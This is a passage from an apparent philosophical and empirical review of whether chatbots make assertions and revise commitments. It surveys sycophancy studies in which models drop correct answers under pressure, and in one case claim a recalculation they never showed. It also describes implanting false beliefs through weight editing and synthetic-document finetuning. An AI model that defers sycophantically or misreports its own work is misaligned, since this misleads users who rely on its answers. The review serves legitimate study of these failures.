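4. To make an assertion, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do.
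5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. Present-day language models therefore cannot make assertions.

Respect here is a disposition to give proper weight to the listener's goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Almotahari supports the second step with a principle of reciprocity. In a joint enterprise, anyone who benefits from another's respect ought to return it, and someone who doesn't is "mooching". If the chatbot had this respect for Anna, she would owe it respect in return. Almotahari holds that we owe language models no such respect, and infers that they do not have it for us. People may still learn from a chatbot, perhaps as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

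The inference is valid, but it is only as secure as our confidence about what we owe to models. Much of that confidence presumably comes from thinking that there is nobody to owe anything to, so the argument won't persuade someone who is unsure about that. The respect Anna would owe is also fairly modest. She would have to take account of the chatbot's goal in the conversation, for instance by telling it what it needs to know to answer her, and it isn't obvious that she has no reason to do this.

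*Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026) also concludes that the chatbot has no commitments, but on the ground that people alone keep score. It sets out three conditions that hold whenever people talk to language models:

- Only people enforce standards of correctness.
- Only people are accountable for what follows.
- An output has standing only if people take it up.

Anna entered "6 grams" on the score and later struck it out. The chatbot supplied sentences for her to assess. According to the paper, a more capable model would make no difference, because having commitments means holding a position in a practice where people assess one another. No test of behaviour could detect such a position.

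This seems right about accountability, since nobody could have punished the chatbot if Anna had taken twelve tablets. It is less convincing about keeping score. Suppose Anna says she is also taking a cold remedy, and the chatbot points out that the remedy contains paracetamol, so eight tablets would put her over the limit. The chatbot has worked out what follows from her claims and found a conflict she had missed. A defender of the paper could reply that the chatbot's remark has no standing until Anna accepts it. Yet Tom's challenge to Ruth obliged her to answer before she accepted it, and the chatbot's remark seems to give Anna just as good a reason to reconsider.

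The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position of their own. Even while that question of status is unsettled, experiments can test how well a model can keep track of commitments and repair them.

### In the game without playing it

More permissive philosophers, such as Pete Wolfendale, look for a status between speaker and mere instrument. Wolfendale follows Brandom in explaining meaning through inference. According to *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, he agrees that current models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, but denies that their output is meaningless. People can talk meaningfully about black holes by relying on experts, and a model may likewise pick up content from the language of the people who wrote its training text.

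Wolfendale compares a model's outputs to rumours. No one in particular stands behind a rumour, but people can still understand it, question it and trace where it came from. This fits Anna's experience fairly well, since someone can refute a rumour on Monday and hear it again on Tuesday. For Wolfendale, the difference between people and current models is that we can ask people for reasons and reshape their views. Within one conversation, that difference is smaller than the comparison suggests, because a model, unlike a rumour, can work out how many tablets there are in 4 grams.

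Wolfendale's essay *Computation and its Connotations* discusses Leif Weatherby's related proposal that language models do not make judgements but offer options for judgement. Wolfendale thinks this is not exactly wrong but badly framed. People also offer options when they are unsure, for instance by saying "It looks like there's a cat there", which withholds the assurance that a plain "There's a cat" would give. A chatbot can write either "6 grams" or "possibly 6 grams, but check the leaflet", and the first invites more reliance than the second. If everything it wrote were only an option, it would be hard to say what the added caution changed.

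Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that the answer depends on one's framework. A theory that explains meaning by a speaker's intentions excludes language models, but one that explains it by a sentence's role in a shared practice can include them. Leighton proposes to ask in what sense, and for what purposes, models take part in language. They are *norm-sensitive*, because they adjust what they say when someone shows them an error, but not *norm-responsible*, because they do not recognise norms as binding on them or treat claims as their own. Responsibility therefore falls on developers, deployers and users.

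Leighton's evidence includes a case very like Anna's. A model that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia accepts the correction to Canberra, but may make the same mistake after the conversation resets. Leighton concludes that "no genuine revision occurred", which is too strong, because someone who changes their mind in the evening and forgets by morning still changed their mind. The repeated mistake shows that the revision did not last. That counts against treating the persona as a responsible speaker, but not against treating the single conversation as one.

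A more practical approach comes from Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, who proposes to identify commitments by experiment. A committed system does the best it can for its goal, and changes its methods as circumstances make the goal harder or easier to reach. Imagine one vegan who would eat meat only if starving, and another who would also eat it to avoid offending a host. Both have a commitment, but the first has a stronger one. In general:

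*One system is more strongly committed to a goal than another if the limitations that defeat it are some, but not all, of those that defeat the other.*

This does not rank every pair. For example, we can't say whether someone who gives in only to hunger is more committed than someone who gives in only to politeness.

An experimenter can make the goal harder for a language model to reach by writing a misleading prompt. Fleig-Goldstein reports that GPT-3, a model from 2020, would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if the user said so, while its successor GPT-4 still answered 6. He counts GPT-4's answer as showing a real but limited commitment to rational norms. Some image generators show the limits of such a commitment. Asked for a room with no elephant, they draw an elephant, apologise when the user objects, and draw another one.

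We could test Anna's chatbot in the same way, by showing it a genuine leaflet, then a forged one, then having the user insist without giving a reason, and finally starting a new conversation. If it failed only in the new conversation, its commitment to the right dose would be limited by memory. Fleig-Goldstein would ask what sort of limit this is. We excuse people for sometimes forgetting, because nobody can acquire a perfect memory. But a pharmacist who forgot every correction overnight would lose the job, however reasonable they were during the day.

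A drawback of his account, which he accepts, is that even a stream that goes round a rock might have a weak commitment to flowing downhill. The stream has no commitment in Brandom's sense, because it has made no claim. The experiments measure how firmly a system keeps to a goal. The test of answerability to reasons also requires evidence that the system changes course in response to good reasons and not bad ones.

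### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Sambrotta says that chatbots only *simulate* assertion. How far a simulation falls short of the real thing depends on what is simulated. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, because a storm consists of wind and rain and the program has neither. But a program that imitates a clerk multiplying 12 by 500 does calculate, because a calculation consists of suitable steps from some numbers to others, whatever carries them out. The program gets 6,000, and the clerk can use the result. Someone who accepts the rule-following argument in full might say that even a pocket calculator only simulates addition, but would then have to say the same of every machine whose results we rely on.

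Much of giving reasons resembles calculation. A limit of 4 grams implies that Anna can take eight tablets, whoever or whatever draws the conclusion. A simulated proof that contains every step is a proof, and mathematicians can check it without knowing anything about its author. If a system could draw the right consequences and notice and repair conflicts, even on unfamiliar subjects, it would be hard to say what this part of its reasoning lacked.

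Standing behind a claim depends partly on whether people treat the claim as binding. Unlike the simulated storm, a wedding on stage has every physical ingredient of a real one. The actors say all the right words but don't become married, because nobody present treats their vows as binding. Recognition can make some imitations real. For example, toy money would become money if every shop accepted it, but shops would soon stop accepting it if nobody would take it from them. Similarly, we could agree to treat a chatbot's word as binding, but the agreement would mean little if the chatbot had no way to keep its word, which was the problem with Monday's apology.

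### What memory would change

Some chatbots can carry notes from one conversation to another. Suppose the chatbot had stored a note after Monday's conversation that it had given Anna the wrong limit and that the right one was 4 grams. If it used the note on Tuesday, the correction would have lasted. Anna could then hold the chatbot to what it had said, and its behaviour could depend on whether she still trusted it. Its corrections would also begin to add up, as a child's do. Repeating a mistake would be worse, because the chatbot would have had the right answer in its notes.

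A note about Anna's conversation would not help Ben, who would still read "6 grams". To withdraw the claim from everyone, the company would have to share the correction across all conversations or retrain the model. Retraining would change both the weights and what the persona says, so it would no longer matter much whether we had called the weights or the persona the speaker.

Leighton thinks memory alone would not make a model's claims its own, because "retrieval is not ownership". A model might look up its note and then repeat or contradict it, depending on how the user worded the question. Leighton also requires the system to identify the earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as limiting what it can now say, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict.

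Most of this could be tested. Suppose Anna mentions on Tuesday that she has a liver condition, for which a doctor might set a lower limit. A chatbot that merely retrieved its note might repeat "4 grams", or give a new figure without mentioning the old one. One that treated the earlier answer as a commitment would explain that it had been talking about healthy adults and that the limit might not apply to her. If it did this reliably on many subjects, Leighton could still object only that it lacked awareness of itself as the one who had made the claim. Brandom's account of scorekeeping does not obviously require more than the ability to acknowledge a claim and answer for it.

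## Experiments that challenge a model's answer

A chatbot that changes its answer when Anna shows it a leaflet may be responding to the leaflet, or it may give way to anyone who objects. To find out which, we also have to object to correct answers, and sometimes object without giving a reason. Many models are sycophantic and give way too easily. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering and agreeable.

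### What a fair test compares

A fair test includes sound objections, which give the model a good reason to change its answer, and also objections that give a bad reason or none at all. A simple measure compares how often the model revises its answers in the two cases:

*Revision measure = percentage of answers revised after sound objections − percentage revised after unsound or empty ones*

A model that gives up every answer scores 0, as does one that never gives up any. A model that revised 80% of its answers after sound objections and 10% after other objections would score 70. Many studies of sycophancy report only how often a model abandons a right answer, so a model that never changes its answers would get a perfect result. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) similarly measures a model's ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. Sinha tested seven widely used assistants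 and found that willingness to change an answer did not make a model selective about when to do so.

An objection is sound if it gives good support for its conclusion, even if that conclusion is false. Anna's leaflet might contain a misprint, and the chatbot would still be right to give it weight. But most experimenters score whether the model moved towards the correct answer, because that is easier. This can mislead, since a model can reach the correct answer by trusting an invented citation.

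Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so they may give those up more readily regardless of the objection. If an experimenter raises sound objections only to wrong answers and empty ones only to right answers, part of the difference in how often the model changes its answer will come from its lower initial confidence in the wrong ones. *Resist and Update* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial cases that present the same disagreement either as testimony from a reliable witness or as mere pressure.

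### How much deference is rational

Changing one's mind because somebody disagrees can be rational, even if that person gives no argument. How far to change it depends on how often the person is right. Bayes' rule states this in terms of odds:

*New odds that the answer is right = old odds × (chance of this objection if the answer is right ÷ chance of it if the answer is wrong)*

Suppose that a model is 80% sure of a claim *p*, which is odds of 4 to 1. A user who is right about such things 70% of the time says that *p* is false. If *p* is true, this user will deny it 30% of the time, and if *p* is false, 70% of the time. The odds fall from 4 to 4 × 30/70, or about 1.7, and the model's confidence falls to about 63%. It should be less sure than before but keep its answer. Other objections would have different effects on the same model:

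| Objection | Odds multiplied by | New odds | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?", from someone who asks this as often about right answers as about wrong ones | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Denial by a source that is right 50% of the time | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Denial by a source that is right 70% of the time | 3/7 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Denial by a source that is right 80% of the time | 1/4 | 1 | 50% |
| Denial by a source that is right 90% of the time | 1/9 | 0.4 | 31% |

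When there are only two possible answers, the model should switch to a source's answer only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. Brandom similarly requires a challenger to be at least as entitled as the speaker, though he doesn't use numbers. A challenge that gives no reason, such as "Are you sure?", should move the model little or not at all. It is slight evidence of an error if people tend to ask this when they have spotted a mistake.

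A model that gives in to a unanimous group is not always at fault, because agreement among independent people can be strong evidence, even though one user repeating the same denial adds none. If four people who are each right only 60% of the time independently deny *p*, a model that was 80% confident in *p* should lower its confidence to 44%.

Bayes' rule is a standard for judging revisions, and models do not follow it closely. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models from several families fail to update accurately when they answer without first reasoning in writing. A researcher can ask a model how confident it is without leaving it any memory of having been asked, which is impossible with people. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found two opposite errors in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing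 an answer made the models more confident in it and slower to change it, yet they gave far more weight to advice against their answer than to advice in its favour. Under Bayes' rule, advice from a user who is right 70% of the time should count equally whether it supports or opposes the model's answer.

A model may end up with the right degree of confidence because it defers to the user, if that deference offsets a tendency to update too little. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, found that a user's opinion shifted a model's stated probabilities more than a third party's did. This always increased the error in models that already updated too much, but it could move models that updated too little towards the probability given by Bayes' rule.

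### How much it matters who objects

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. Different prompts attributed the same claim to the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

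The models followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's. This is roughly how the models should respond under Bayes' rule. However, they also followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party who had offered just as little support.

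The researchers then told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the user's opinion had about as much effect as before. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models defer to users mostly because they put too much weight on claims in the prompt, and less because they seek approval. Training that rewarded agreement may still have produced the habit, since a habit can persist when agreeing no longer brings approval.

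In another comparison, half the questions were ones the model had first answered incorrectly, and the suggested answers to those were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Opus 5 would score much better on a sycophancy benchmark, but it barely distinguished a credible source from a user. Sonnet 5 distinguished them better, with a difference of 20 points against 6, but it accepted users' unsupported suggestions too often to be considered a careful judge.

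Labels such as "expert" also have a large effect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models received conflicting advice from a human and another language model. Models that changed their answers tended to move towards the human when the prompt called that person an expert. When the prompt called the human a friend, they did so only 28% to 40% of the time, depending on the set of questions. They followed the expert's advice even when it was wrong. This is not irrational in itself, because experts are usually worth trusting, but anyone can add the word "expert" to a prompt.

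In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models, most of them older, that experts or most people favoured a certain answer. On factual questions, the models gave up wrong answers for right ones 40% of the time and right answers for wrong ones 32% of the time. GPT-4o was more selective, at 21% and 6%. Since the prompts contained no argument, the models must have relied on what they already knew. On moral questions both figures were 37%, which Kim and Flanigan describe as a failure to tell good influence from bad. But before any pressure, the models had agreed with the benchmark's moral verdicts on two-option questions only about half the time. They had no apparent way to know which suggestions the benchmark counted as helpful, so the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a moral argument.

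### Objections that give no reason

Models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks the question again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, control for this by running every conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once with only that line deleted. They measure the objection's effect as the difference between the two. They ran about 760,000 conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

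Some models changed their answers more when a user stated the opposite opinion, and others when a user merely disputed the answer. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the verdict. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after an opinion and 22 points after a dispute. Across ten of the models, the rankings by these two effects were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading.

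Objections had much more effect when the model was uncertain, as Bayes' rule would predict. Huang and Zhang measured uncertainty by asking each question many times and checking how often the answers agreed. A fairly confident contrary opinion moved models about 40 points more on questions where their answers were split than on questions where they always gave the same answer. But in the models this opinion affected most, about half of the total effect came from questions on which they had seemed certain.

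Huang and Zhang also asked six of the models to track two counters through many rounds of arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed fresh working in 15% of its replies when nobody objected and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculations reached the right side of the question. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, with a gap of 65 percentage points when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated a contrary opinion. In one case it had correctly worked through 54 rounds, but when the user disagreed, it announced a recalculation, showed none and gave a new, wrong value.

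Sonnet 4.6 revised its answers after objections that contained no argument, but often for a reason it had found itself. When Tom asks Ruth "Are you sure?", she may look at the berry again and see that she was wrong. The revision measure would count this against her, as it does every revision after an empty challenge. A fairer version would count only the correct answers that a model abandons after an empty challenge, and also check whether the model did any new work.

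Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that how much new work a model does after a challenge depends on how long its reply can be. Lee told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from a set of science questions. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when its reply was limited to 96 tokens, and 43% when the limit was 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8% to 14%.

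Lee derives a rule for when such a challenge improves a model's accuracy. Let *a* be the share of questions the model first gets right, *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. Then:

*Change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak*

A challenge raises accuracy when *a*, the share of answers that were right at first, is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. With the longer replies, Qwen3-4B started with 66% right. After the empty challenge, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, a gain of 14.7 percentage points, and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, a loss of 9 points, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. At the same rates, the challenge would have lowered its accuracy if it had started with more than about 76% right.

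A model's apology is weak evidence that it has revised anything. OLMo-2 7B, another of Lee's models, began 80% of its longer replies on MMLU by conceding to the user, but abandoned only 20% of its right answers. Some actual revisions are hard to justify by Bayes' rule. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers in which it had been at least 90% confident, even when it had room to check them.

Room to reason helps a model respond to a challenge only if the question involves something to work out. For short factual answers, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers without fixing wrong ones. A model that misremembers a date has no calculation to redo. In statics, the study of forces on structures at rest, a model can check its answer by working through the problem again. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student insists that a correct solution is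 wrong. On problems the models had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% of the time. Three models whose weights anyone can download did so 35% of the time on average.

Empty challenges had large effects on earlier models too. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on seven tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). The direction of the changes depended on the task. When judging whether a summary was accurate, eight of the ten models changed their verdicts mostly from accurate to inaccurate, which Laban and colleagues suggest may have been caution. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023)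 found sycophancy in assistants already on the market and traced it partly to the human ratings used in training, which reward agreement.

### Objections that give a reason

A bad argument is a harder test than an empty challenge, because the model has to work out what is wrong with it. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong answers to MMLU questions, then showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly, without any sign that a user disagreed. Among seven models, Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23% and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97%. One-sentence arguments were on average nearly as effective as ten-sentence ones. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate in all seven, by an average of 7 percentage points, although this did not make the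 argument any better.

These models answered without writing out their reasoning, and doing so might have helped them find the flaws. Some of the arguments might have persuaded a person too. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not give the models equally good arguments for right answers, so their figures provide only the second half of the revision measure.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models fail to recognize the better argument or recognize it and defer anyway. They collected pairs of conflicting responses to the same multiple-choice question and used one of each pair as a user's rebuttal to the other. According to Nikeghbal and colleagues, models often deferred to the rebuttal in conversation, though they could identify the correct response when shown the two side by side. A model can evidently tell a good reason from a bad one but fail to use that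 ability when a user is speaking, a difficulty similar to the one Sheba the chimpanzee had when she could see the sweets.

A justification usually makes a wrong answer more persuasive. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models a wrong answer that another model had produced, along with that model's reasoning. Performance fell by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for two other ways of presenting a wrong answer. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 models that four other models favoured a wrong answer. On MMLU, the models gave in 23% of the time. This rose to 25% when the others added a one-line reason, even though the reasons were bad, and fell to 19% when the others said they were certain.

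Hussain and Nielbo also cite *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan and colleagues, 2024), which found that models given conflicting texts judged them by their relevance to the question and largely ignored the signs of credibility that a person would look for. The newer models that Shapira and colleagues tested do respond to apparent credibility, at least when the prompt states it outright.

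Some well-known tests give models no good reason to change their answers. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. *FIGS* (2026) describes the four levels of challenge used. The first was a plain contradiction, and the next three added, in turn, a claim to expertise, a justification and an invented citation. According to *PARROT* (2025), the *SycEval* models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Plain contradictions were the most likely to lead models to correct a wrong answer, and invented citations were the most likely to make them abandon a right one.

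*FIGS* points out that the 58% figure includes corrections, so it counts some improvements as sycophancy. But those improvements are not clear evidence that models respond to good reasons. When *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reran the test, even the rebuttals that pointed to the right answer came with fabricated support, and a model that corrected itself because of an invented citation was right by luck.

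Another way to test a model is to take a reason away. Suppose a job requires a degree or ten years' experience, and a candidate has both. If the degree turns out to be fake, the candidate still meets the requirement. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) uses fictional candidates and fixed rules, among other material, and finds that models tend to change their answers when someone withdraws a supporting reason, even if the answers are still justified. They seem to react to the retraction without checking what else supports the answer. On Brandom's account, a speaker who loses one ground for a claim remains entitled to it if another ground is enough.

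Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, report both of the rates that the revision measure needs. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it had answered wrongly, the researchers gave it a reference note that supported the right answer. The table gives the results for four small models, along with those of the two Claude models:

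| Model | Source | Revised after better support | Revised after weaker support | Revision measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Ma and colleagues | 54% | 17% | 37 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Ma and colleagues | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ma and colleagues | 61% | 71% | −10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ma and colleagues | 64% | 74% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Shapira and colleagues | 98% | 78% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shapira and colleagues | 27% | 21% | 6 |

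We cannot compare the Claude models with the others, because Shapira and colleagues compared a credible source with a user and supplied no evidence beyond the source's word. Ma and colleagues' scoring also makes a low score more likely, because a revision after evidence counts only if the model reaches the right answer, while any wrong answer under pressure counts as giving in. Still, the difference between Qwen3-8B and the Llama models is too large to be an effect of the scoring, since all four models took the same test. The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they used evidence to correct wrong ones.

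When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, all four models used it less, by 7 to 15 points. Some of that drop is reasonable, because a reference work is usually more reliable than an unknown user. But the note contained facts that were relevant to the question no matter who supplied them.

### Teaching models to accept good corrections

Developers can make a model less sycophantic by training it on pairs of responses in which the better one keeps a right answer under pressure. When Ma and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of fact-checking questions, the model gave in to pressure 33 points less often, but it also used good evidence about 50 points less often. They then trained the models both to resist pressure and to use good evidence. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two skills did not improve together.

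Shapira and colleagues found a similar connection inside two small models. Out of billions of weights, they set to zero 1,000 that contributed to sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less often, even on questions not used to choose the weights, and their general abilities barely changed. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Giving in to users and accepting reliable corrections therefore seem to depend partly on the same weights.

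Hussain and Nielbo tried six methods of making models resist a group that is wrong. In five of them, the model had to answer immediately, and the methods that increased resistance also made models less likely to accept the group's answer when it was right. The best published method improved resistance by 8 points on MMLU but reduced acceptance of correct answers by 15. In the sixth method, the model worked through the question before answering. On MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, this improved resistance by 7 points and acceptance by nearly 10. On harder science questions and factual recall, it was no better than the other methods.

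This may explain why other studies are less encouraging about reasoning. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that asking models to reason did not reliably protect them from bad influence while keeping them open to good influence. Kim and Flanigan found that it made models follow both helpful and misleading suggestions more often. A model that has worked out the answer can weigh it against other people's answers, but if it cannot work out the answer, reasoning may only give it more ways to justify accepting theirs.

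In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) argue that the usual training fails because its examples never show the model when to believe a source. They tested this with an artificial task in which a witness contradicts the model and states how often the witness is right. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B accepted a reliable witness's claims 67% of the time and rejected those of a witness no better than chance 52% of the time, which gives a revision measure of about 19. The usual training could make the model accept both witnesses' claims or reject both, but it left the measure between −16 and 8.

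Yang and Yeung then trained the model on examples where the right response was to switch only if the witness's reliability exceeded the model's own confidence, as in the table for Bayes' rule. On familiar wordings, the trained model accepted the reliable witness and rejected the coin-toss witness every time. On a wider range of reliabilities and levels of confidence, its decisions were right 84% of the time, up from 64%. The more confident it was, the more reliable the witness had to be for it to switch, as the rule requires. Training the model only to imitate the correct responses did not work.

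The trained model relied on the figure the witness stated, even when a separate audit of the witness's record contradicted it. Someone who took the figure as a reason would see that the audit undermined it. Experiments like these can show that a model distinguishes better support from worse, but not that it takes the support *as* support, which for McDowell would mean being able to ask whether the witness's figure should count at all. A model could score perfectly by learning which features of an objection usually go with a correct answer. Varying the objections makes this less likely, and the audit exposed a shortcut that the original test had missed. A revised answer also doesn't show whether the model has corrected its related beliefs, or whether the reason it gives for the change is what caused it.

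McDowell's requirements extend to unfamiliar kinds of reason, so it matters how far the training carries over. Yang and Yeung's model learned from figures such as 0.75. It made the right decision 81% of the time when the witness said "75%", but only 43% of the time when the witness claimed to be right in about 3 of 4 similar cases. It had learned to use a number written in certain ways, but had not understood that 0.75, 75% and 3 of 4 mean the same thing.

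*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) had more success with unfamiliar kinds of persuasion. Researchers trained models to resist two of three types of appeal (to credibility, emotion or logic), and the models also became better at keeping correct answers under the third. But a merely stubborn model would improve in the same way. Yang and Yeung used a single artificial task, and Ma and colleagues tested their models on new questions from the same sets, so neither result shows whether a model that learned to accept good corrections about history would also accept them about medicine.

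## Experiments that change what a model believes

When Ruth took back "raspberry", she had to take back "ripe" too. An experiment that scores only the corrected sentence would miss the second change. A speaker who accepts a claim is committed to its consequences, even unnoticed ones, and must drop whatever the claim rules out. Researchers test whether language models make these further changes by giving a model a new belief and then asking about related matters. They often choose a false belief, because the training text probably doesn't include what would follow from it, so the model has to work that out.

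### What should change with one claim

Suppose a model comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. Some of its other answers should change and some should not:

| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the tower in? | France | Italy |
| Which way should a driver leave Lyon to reach it? | North | South-east |
| Who is mayor of the city around it? | The mayor of Paris | The mayor of Rome |
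| Where is the "Iron Lady", as the French call it? | Paris | Rome |
| Which time zone is it in? | Central European | Central European |
| How tall is it? | 330 metres | 330 metres |
| Which city has the Louvre? | Paris | Paris |

Paris and Rome keep the same time, so the time zone should stay the same even though the reason for it has changed. Language models often get this sort of case wrong. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* gave ten models a rule for choosing a candidate: take the one with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. All ten chose correctly. The researchers then withdrew the priority. The models were right 93.1% of the time when another candidate should now win, but only 46.7% of the time when the same candidate still won on score. Letting them reason briefly first raised the second figure to 74.5%.

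Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. Someone who accepts that the tower is in Rome could conclude that workers later moved it, or that the fair took place in Rome. Some of their other beliefs have to change, but logic alone does not determine which ones. A fair test should therefore check whether the answers are consistent with each other, without requiring a particular explanation.

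### Three ways to implant a claim

The simplest method is to state the claim in the prompt. This doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends with the conversation. *LMEnt* (2025) gave a model the text "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". This worked best when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in the training data. That fits Bayes' rule, under which a belief with more evidence behind it should be harder to change. But a model that continues with "Rome" may only be copying the previous sentence.

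Direct editing changes a model's weights. Some layers of a transformer take in a vector for a subject and put out a vector carrying facts about it. The editor calculates what output would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", then alters the weights so that the tower's vector produces that output, while trying not to change the output for other subjects.

The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model further on documents that take the claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this in three steps:

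1. They described in several paragraphs a world in which the claim was true, with supporting background and some of its consequences.
2. A language model used the description to write news articles, textbook passages and other documents, and then revised them.
3. They mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text.

For the tower, the documents might include a Roman hotel's brochure and a history of the World's Fair that explains how the tower came to be in Italy. Both this method and direct editing affect every later conversation. Anna's chatbot would have needed a change that lasting to stop giving Ben the wrong dose.

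### What edited models miss

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents about 5,000 changes to facts, with questions much like those in the table. Some questions combine the new fact with another one, as the question about the mayor does. Others use a different name for the subject or check facts that should have stayed the same.

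In tests on five models, three editing methods usually changed the target fact, but the edited models did poorly on most kinds of related question. Larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best but still left many errors. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models have particular trouble with two-step questions and do worse as the number of steps grows.

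An edited model of this kind is closer to the parrot than to Ruth, because little follows from its new response. The editing method may be partly responsible. If a network stores "the tower is in France" separately from "the tower is in Paris", changing one leaves the other in place, and nothing prompts the model to compare them unless somebody asks it to reason about both.

### The reversal curse

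Ordinary training can also give a model a belief without the beliefs that follow from it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" about invented celebrities failed to learn that B is A. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives the example of Daphne Barrington. The training text always gave her name before describing her as the director of "A Journey Through Time", and the models could not name her when asked who directed that film.

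The reversal curse looks like a serious failure by Brandom's standard. He explains names partly by the fact that if Rex is the dog next door, we can replace "Rex" with "the dog next door", or the other way around. A model with the reversal curse can make the replacement in only one direction.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same celebrity facts in two ways. With all the facts in its prompt, the model answered nearly every reversed question correctly. After training on them, it answered almost none correctly, which is worse than guessing at random from the options. It chose names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question. The model could evidently reason from a claim in its prompt, but it did not apply that reasoning to what it had learned in training.

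The researchers then had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt, and added those inferences to the training text. Training on the expanded text raised the score on reversed questions nearly to the level reached with the facts in the prompt. Training without those inferences also gave better than chance scores on reversals when the facts belonged to a large, connected body of knowledge about kinds of animals and objects, with nonsense names in place of the real ones. Other facts in such a body of knowledge can also support the reversed claim.

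*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most facts appear in it only rarely. Training on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, helped considerably.

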